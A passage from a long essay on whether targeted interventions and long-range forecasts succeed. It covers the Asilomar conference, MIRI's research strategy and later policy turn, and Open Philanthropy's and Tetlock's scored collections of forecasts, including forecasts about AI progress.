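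Muehlhauser and Sinick do give figures for China's one-child policy. They record that fertility fell from 5.9 children per woman in 1970 to 2.63 in 1980, and later to 1.63. The government imposed the one-child limit nationally only in 1979 and 1980, so more than three quarters of the fall came before the limit could have had much effect. Sinick suspected that the drop was not much larger than it would have been without the policy.

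Later evidence supports the same conclusion. China allowed two children from 2016 and three from 2021, yet fertility kept falling, to about one child per woman. In Thailand, fertility fell from more than five children per woman to fewer than two between 1970 and 2000 without a one-child rule. Neither comparison is decisive, because Thailand is a different country and Chinese families may have come to prefer one child after 35 years of the policy. Chinese officials were also already urging people to marry later and have fewer children when fertility fell in the 1970s. A historian therefore has to say whether they are imagining China without the 1980 limit or without the whole programme.

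Even a firm figure for the missing births would not show whether the policy did good. Sinick listed higher savings and more money for each child as benefits, and human rights violations and a shortage of women as harms. He guessed, from what he called very superficial considerations, that the policy was bad on balance. He recorded it as a targeted intervention of ambiguous sign, which is a more troubling result than no effect.

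The most hopeful story came from the economist Lant Pritchett, in a conversation with GiveWell. He said that the Ford Foundation set up a think tank in India about ten years before the country's 1991 financial crisis, and that the think tank influenced most of the people who ensured that India adopted good policies in response. He estimated that India's recovery was worth trillions of dollars. Sinick asked him for papers on the subject, but Pritchett had heard the story from some of the people involved and knew of none. A researcher he recommended didn't reply.

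Because the sum is so large, it matters more what would have happened without the grant. If recovery was worth $1 trillion and the think tank raised the chance of recovery by one percentage point, the grant was worth $10 billion. It was worth far less if the same officials would have done the same things anyway, and they had other reasons to. Manmohan Singh, the finance minister, had studied economics at Cambridge and Oxford, and the International Monetary Fund was demanding reforms in return for loans. The Ford Foundation also made many grants, and people retell the story of the one that seems to have worked.

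Unfortunately, Sinick could not check the story, which was one of the few examples of a broad intervention on his list. The think tank spread economic ideas without aiming at a particular crisis, the kind of work that proposition P was supposed to favour. Pritchett added that the think tank had appeared to have no impact for ten years, so a funder who reviewed the grant in the ninth year might well have ended it.

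### Warnings that defeat themselves

Heeded warnings can look like failed forecasts, so they also distort any count of how often forecasters were right. Suppose a historian collects twenty old warnings, ten of which were sound, and people heeded seven of the sound ones in time to avert disaster. Only the other three predicted disasters happened. The historian counts three correct warnings in twenty and concludes that the forecasters were poor, although half the warnings were sound and seven helped avert disasters.

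The reactor study shows the same effect in reverse. It regained its reputation because nobody had acted on its main finding in time. If the NRC had retrained every operator to deal with small leaks in 1976, the Three Mile Island accident might not have happened, and the study might have remained discredited because of its faulty numbers.

Arrhenius's forecast was similarly easy to score because people largely ignored it. When people do take precautions against a predicted danger, a historian can look at places that took none, or see whether the danger appears once people relax the precautions. The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA allows the second check.

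### MIRI returns to Asilomar

Sinick doesn't appear to have done a second round of research. Muehlhauser had begun the project in order to write a reply to Aaronson, but he doesn't appear to have published one. MIRI did continue to study the general question through Grace's case studies.

Sinick had barely looked into Asilomar. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, set out to learn how closely the conference resembled work on AI safety and whether it had succeeded. She began from six features that, according to Alexander Berger of GiveWell, made AI safety work look unpromising:

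- The problem is unlike earlier ones.
- Few eminent scientists are worried about it.
- The prediction is complicated.
- The remedy is useful only if the danger is real.
- There is little feedback on whether the remedy is working.
- Action begins fifteen years or more before the expected event.

If history contains few successes with these features, either such efforts usually fail or people seldom make them. Only the first explanation is a reason for pessimism.

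In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared, among other things, that a common gut bacterium might acquire cancer genes. At the Asilomar conference the next year, they replaced the halt with graded safety rules. Grace found that, as in work on AI, the prediction was complicated, feedback was scarce and most of the remedies were narrow. But eminent scientists led the effort, and they could already do the experiments they feared. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, told her that the participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away, so the conference was not an attempt at long-range planning.

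The conference didn't avert a disaster either. Over the following years, scientists made huge numbers of recombinant organisms while the authorities loosened the rules, and nothing serious happened. This is good evidence that there was almost no danger to begin with, rather than that the rules had removed it. The conference did improve laboratory safety. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on the study adds that the conference plausibly prevented government regulation, which is a benefit only if scientists regulate themselves better than a government would.

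Grace also asked whether the rules would have worked against a real threat. A precaution that works well against repeated small accidents can be almost useless against a single fatal one. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes about once a month and better procedures halve the risk. If the organism causes a stomach ache, the procedures halve the harm, but if the first escape destroys civilization, they delay that by only about a month.

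She also found no evidence that anyone had foreseen recombinant DNA technology many years ahead, yet the scientists stopped their experiments and agreed on rules within about two years of the first alarm. This suggests that people can sometimes organize quickly without decades of preparation. But the danger turned out not to be real, so the case doesn't show that a quick response would have been good enough against a real danger.

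Grace credited her criteria to a 2015 conversation with Berger and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, not to Sinick's study. She was asking nearly the same question as Sinick, but there is no sign that his answers influenced hers.

### From mathematics to a campaign

MIRI had chosen targeted research before Sinick started, so his findings did not lead to that choice. On 27 October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky discussed strategy with three outsiders: Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford and later a founder of the AI company Anthropic (MIRI 2014). In the transcript, Muehlhauser says he came to favor technical research over strategy research at the beginning of 2013, some months before he first emailed Sinick.

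He said that nobody else would do the technical work and that some strategic insights would come only from doing it. He added that the work attracted more capable people than strategy research did, that it was easier to get academics interested in it, and that other groups had taken over MIRI's earlier activities. None of these reasons is based on history, and Grace's Asilomar report doesn't use Sinick's findings to defend the mathematics either.

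The conversation shows that the plan depended heavily on a detailed forecast. Muehlhauser thought the easiest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and other narrow algorithms. MIRI was studying a different kind of system, designed for safety from the start. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching an arbitrary AI project thirty years later with results that would make it safe, because its builders would need to have cared about safety all along.

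Steinhardt objected that this was a matter of degree, and that the more safety research people did, the later in a project they could apply it. Amodei doubted that a system would be dangerous merely because nobody understood the inner workings of some of its parts, such as machine vision. AI companies later trained large neural networks, which was close to the route Muehlhauser thought easiest, and no major company built the kind of system MIRI had in mind. MIRI's leaders had foreseen that risk and accepted it, so the plan failed despite a correct forecast of the likely route.

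MIRI has since changed its priorities, putting policy and communications ahead of research in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. In October 2025 MIRI (2025) was promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. A treaty against one technology is as narrowly targeted as the mathematics was, so MIRI has not moved to the broad interventions that proposition P would recommend. The timing has changed more, because in 2013 MIRI was preparing for events that it placed at least a few decades away, and by 2026 it was trying to stop work that companies were already doing.

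## Scored collections of forecasts: Open Philanthropy's later work

MIRI chose its cases one at a time. A researcher can instead take many forecasts from one source and judge each right or wrong. If she picks the source without knowing how its forecasts turned out, she avoids much of the selection bias in the 2013 list, though she still learns only about forecasts, not plans.

Muehlhauser studied scored collections of forecasts at Open Philanthropy to inform the funder's long-term giving. This included "hits-based" grants, which will probably fail but would do a great deal of good if they succeeded. He published findings in 2016 and 2019 without mentioning the MIRI study, although he was returning to half of its question.

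### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

Herman Kahn made his name as a strategist of nuclear war and then turned to forecasting. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener (not the Norbert Wiener who wrote to the car workers' union) published *The Year 2000*, which includes a list of 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by that year. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each item independently on a five-point scale:

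1. "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that came true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that came true.
3. "Not Yet": it might still happen.
4. "Oops": wrong.
5. "What?": as in, what were they thinking?

Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 percent passed. This rule was strict enough that a forecast failed if seven judges said "Okay" and one said "Not Yet", because the average was 2.125. The share of forecasts that most judges thought had come true may therefore be higher than 45 percent. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers, and some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

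Whether 45 percent is a bad result depends partly on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that for each item "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. They may have expected 90 to 95 of the items to come true, or they may have meant only that 90 to 95 of them each had a good chance, perhaps 65 to 90 percent.

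Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, argues that Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 successes. His evidence is their shorter list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. If every item on the main list was more likely than every item on the shorter one, each main-list item must have had a probability above 83 percent.

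That condition may well not hold. January is colder than March, but some days in March are colder than some days in January, and two lists of inventions can overlap in the same way. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser takes this to apply to the book's broad scenarios, which is reasonable, since it would be odd to say about a list of inventions with a deadline.

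### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, is only part of accuracy. The Brier score measures accuracy more fully. For a forecast with probability *f*, it is

score = (*f* − *x*)²

where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers average this over all the forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and anyone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

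If Kahn and Wiener put 92.5 percent on every item and 45 of the 100 came true, each success would score (0.925 − 1)², or about 0.006, and each failure would score 0.925², or about 0.856. The average would be 0.45 × 0.006 + 0.55 × 0.856, or about 0.47. Saying 50 percent every time would have earned a much better score of 0.25. Even if they put only 65 percent on each item, they would score about 0.29, so they look overconfident on the milder reading too.

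A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who said 45 percent for every item on the list would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored 0.2475, barely better than the 0.25 earned by saying 50 percent every time. To do much better, a forecaster needs resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. We can't tell from Albright's result whether Kahn and Wiener had resolution, because they expressed roughly the same confidence in all 100 items. Scoring their 25 "less likely" innovations as well would help. If far fewer than 45 percent of those came true, Kahn and Wiener could tell likely inventions from unlikely ones, even though they were overconfident about both.

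### Seven obstacles

Muehlhauser went on to look for other large collections of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. His main conclusion, as Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, was that it is difficult to learn much from them. He gave seven reasons:

1. Many forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 put a central data store with "wide access" in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether the early internet qualifies depends on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.
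2. Some precise forecasts are hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources available disagreed, and one of them counted from age 15.
3. Forecasters seldom say how confident they are, or they use words such as "likely", which people understand very differently.
4. There is usually no baseline, so nobody can tell whether the forecasts were hard.
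5. Forecasters often had little reason to try to be accurate, because nobody planned to check.
6. When one method does better than another, researchers usually can't tell why, because few studies assign forecasters to methods at random.
7. Past forecasts may differ too much from the ones a funder needs.

The missing baselines matter most for judging a success rate. One of Muehlhauser's examples of a precise forecast, made in 1972, was that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so a strict judge would mark the forecast wrong. But carbon dioxide had risen by only about 9 parts per million in the previous ten years, to 327. Extending that trend in a straight line gives about 352 for 2000, which is 18 too low, while the forecast was only 10 too high. The forecaster saw something that the trend didn't show, and a count of right and wrong forecasts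 would hide this. Nobody can make the same comparison for Kahn and Wiener's list, because nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same innovations.

Open Philanthropy also paid for a new study. Muehlhauser had been impressed by how openly Fye and colleagues documented their 2013 review of technology forecasts, and he commissioned a follow-up on long-range forecasts, which Mullins completed in 2018. Mullins registered the design in advance, but treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. That works for inventions but is a poor way to score quantities. For example, a forecast that a town will have 50,000 people in 2000 is 2 percent too high if the town has 49,000 that year. But if the town doesn't reach 50,000 until 2015, Mullins's method would treat the forecast as fifteen years early. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study,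 though he thought others could rescore the forecasts collected for it.

Researchers starting a new study can avoid most of these obstacles by asking precise questions, requiring probabilities and choosing a baseline in advance. But they then have to wait at least ten years for the answers, so Muehlhauser needed a study that somebody had started long before.

### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

Philip Tetlock, whose book Sinick never got round to reading, had started one. Most of the evidence Tetlock had published by 2019 concerned much shorter periods. His Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, mainly covered events one to six months away. The project's best participants, known as superforecasters, were about as accurate 375 days before a question closed as 125 days before. This is consistent with accuracy declining slowly, but it can't show what happens after ten years.

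The experts in Tetlock's earlier *Expert Political Judgment* project made some forecasts for 10 and 25 years ahead. But when he published the book in 2005, only a few of the 10-year forecasts had come due, and "long-term" in his results usually meant three to five years. Tetlock later wrote that his experts' accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out", and people have cited this as proof that long-range forecasting is hopeless. When Muehlhauser looked up the scores, he found a smaller decline than he had expected.

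The last of the 25-year forecasts in two of Tetlock's sets came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, with support from Open Philanthropy. They thanked Muehlhauser for "prodding" and said that without him they might never have written the paper.

Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, with a verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions secede. Participants counted as experts if they had worked on the subject professionally, and the others were highly educated generalists. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

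Tetlock and colleagues compared their Brier scores with two baselines. One always predicts no change. The other gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which change actually occurred. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so this baseline has the benefit of hindsight. Lower scores are better:

| Question and period | No change | Actual average rate | Non-experts | Experts |
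|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All these scores are far below 0.25, which is weak evidence of skill because changes were rare and even predicting no change scores well. Comparing the columns is more informative. At 25 years, experts on nuclear weapons gave an average probability of 72 percent to the declarations that happened and 9 percent to those that didn't. Non-experts gave 52 and 13 percent. On borders, experts did no better than non-experts, but both groups beat the baselines.

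The 25-year nuclear scores exaggerate how far ahead the experts could see. The question was whether a country would declare itself a nuclear power at any time within the period. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998, so an expert who predicted in 1997 that it would test within 25 years had to be right about only the next year. The 25-year results contain five declarations: India, Pakistan and North Korea in the 1988 forecasts, and Pakistan and North Korea again in the 1997 forecasts. Only North Korea's 2006 test came more than ten years after a forecast, the one made in 1988, and only four experts took part in 1988.

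The border questions are a better test of long-range forecasting, since four of the nine changes came after the first ten years. Over 25 years, non-experts gave an average probability of 41 percent to the changes that happened and 14 percent to those that didn't. But the 41 percent average includes both early and late changes, so it may hide weaker foresight about the late ones.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that they had chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and they attributed whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Still, nobody had scored such forecasts systematically before, and the results contradict the strong claim that experts cannot predict anything more than five years ahead. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), the nuclear experts' advantage also held whatever probability a decision-maker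 chose as the threshold for acting. That matters for planning because governments differ in how many false alarms they will tolerate.

The forecasts of nuclear war are less encouraging. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5 percent, while the others said 13 percent. No such war happened, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. Anyone forecasting rare catastrophes faces the same problem, that a single event can reverse the ranking. For the next hundred years the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40 and 42 percent, so knowing which group had forecast better would not help anyone choose between them.

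### Karnofsky's defence of past futurists

Whether long-range forecasting is feasible depends on the question and the forecaster. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but nobody can predict the next coin toss. Kahn and Wiener made a similar point in 1967, writing that planners can usefully look further ahead in laying out a city than in international relations. A more useful question is how accurately people forecast events similar to the one of interest.

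Holden Karnofsky, by then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know about forecasts resembling those about advanced AI. He asked a research group, Arb, to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. They were famous for their stories, so he had not picked them for being right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and left the fiction out. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), gives these success rates for predictions of 30 years or more, leaving out ambiguous ones:

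| Writer | All predictions | Predictions rated difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would study documents and read passages from books on their telephone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky called Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. He argued that today's forecasts about AI deserve more trust than any of these science fiction writers' predictions, because most of those were casual, while researchers have spent thousands of hours on the arguments about AI.

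Karnofsky admitted that he had no clear benchmark for a good success rate. The difficulty ratings substitute for one, but Arb's scorers had to guess decades later how far each prediction departed from the conventional wisdom of its time. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on the "difficult" predictions than on the whole set, which suggests that the ratings may not measure how hard a prediction was to get right. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions.

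Karnofsky also read Kahn and Wiener's 45 percent differently from Muehlhauser. He agreed that past forecasters were overconfident, but denied that this shows they lacked foresight. The distinction is sound, and it matters because readers can correct for overconfidence. If they know that about 45 percent of a forecaster's "very likely" inventions arrive, they can treat those inventions as 45 percent likely. This correction doesn't help if the forecaster's inventions arrive no more often than anyone else's, and without a baseline, Karnofsky could not rule that out.

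The blogger Dan Luu reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in 2022. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found their record "quite bad", in the words of the summary in *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He took this as evidence against present efforts to predict the long-run future. About half of the predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 were at least weakly true, but among his 1999 predictions for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. The accuracy of futurists varies a great deal depending on which futurists a researcher picks and how far ahead their predictions look.

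### Open Philanthropy scores itself

Open Philanthropy's staff often attach forecasts to their grants, such as a 70 percent chance that a charity will have staff in two more countries by a given date. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 forecasts and scored 743 of them as true or false. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reported an average Brier score of 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50 percent.

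Most of the shortfall was in resolution. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, except for just eight events that staff considered more than 90 percent likely, only slightly more than half of which happened. Muehlhauser suggested that people can become well calibrated by reflecting on the limits of what they know, but that good resolution takes research, and staff usually spent only seconds or minutes on a forecast.

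Forecasts with longer horizons were about as accurate as the rest. This is limited evidence about long-range forecasting, because only 13 percent of the forecasts had horizons of four or more years, and Prieto suspected that staff made longer forecasts only about things that seemed predictable. The person who made a forecast usually also scored it. In 2019 Muehlhauser had hoped that such records would eventually show whether the funder could forecast accurately ten years ahead, but three years later they could not yet show this. Coefficient Giving closed its separate Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, though it continues to make key forecasting grants through other funds.

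### Forecasts about AI

In 2019, Open Philanthropy also commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. The questions looked from six months to more than six years ahead, and 69 of the 111 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that the forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out on average, so the forecasts showed no overall bias, but they were only narrowly better than chance.

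Forecasters in a larger tournament made the same error about benchmarks. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

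By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. One asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tons, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

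Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple baselines (predicting no change and extending the current trend). Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend baseline. The baselines had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. For planning around advanced AI, the four AI questions matter more than the average of the 38, and they were among the questions on which the superforecasters did worst.

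The Forecasting Research Institute had also hoped to learn whose views about the distant future deserve most trust. If accurate short-term forecasters had agreed about the risks to humanity by 2100, that would have been some reason to believe them. But it found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The questions concerned events less than three years away, a much shorter period than long-range forecasts cover.

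The next large group of forecasts can be scored in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.
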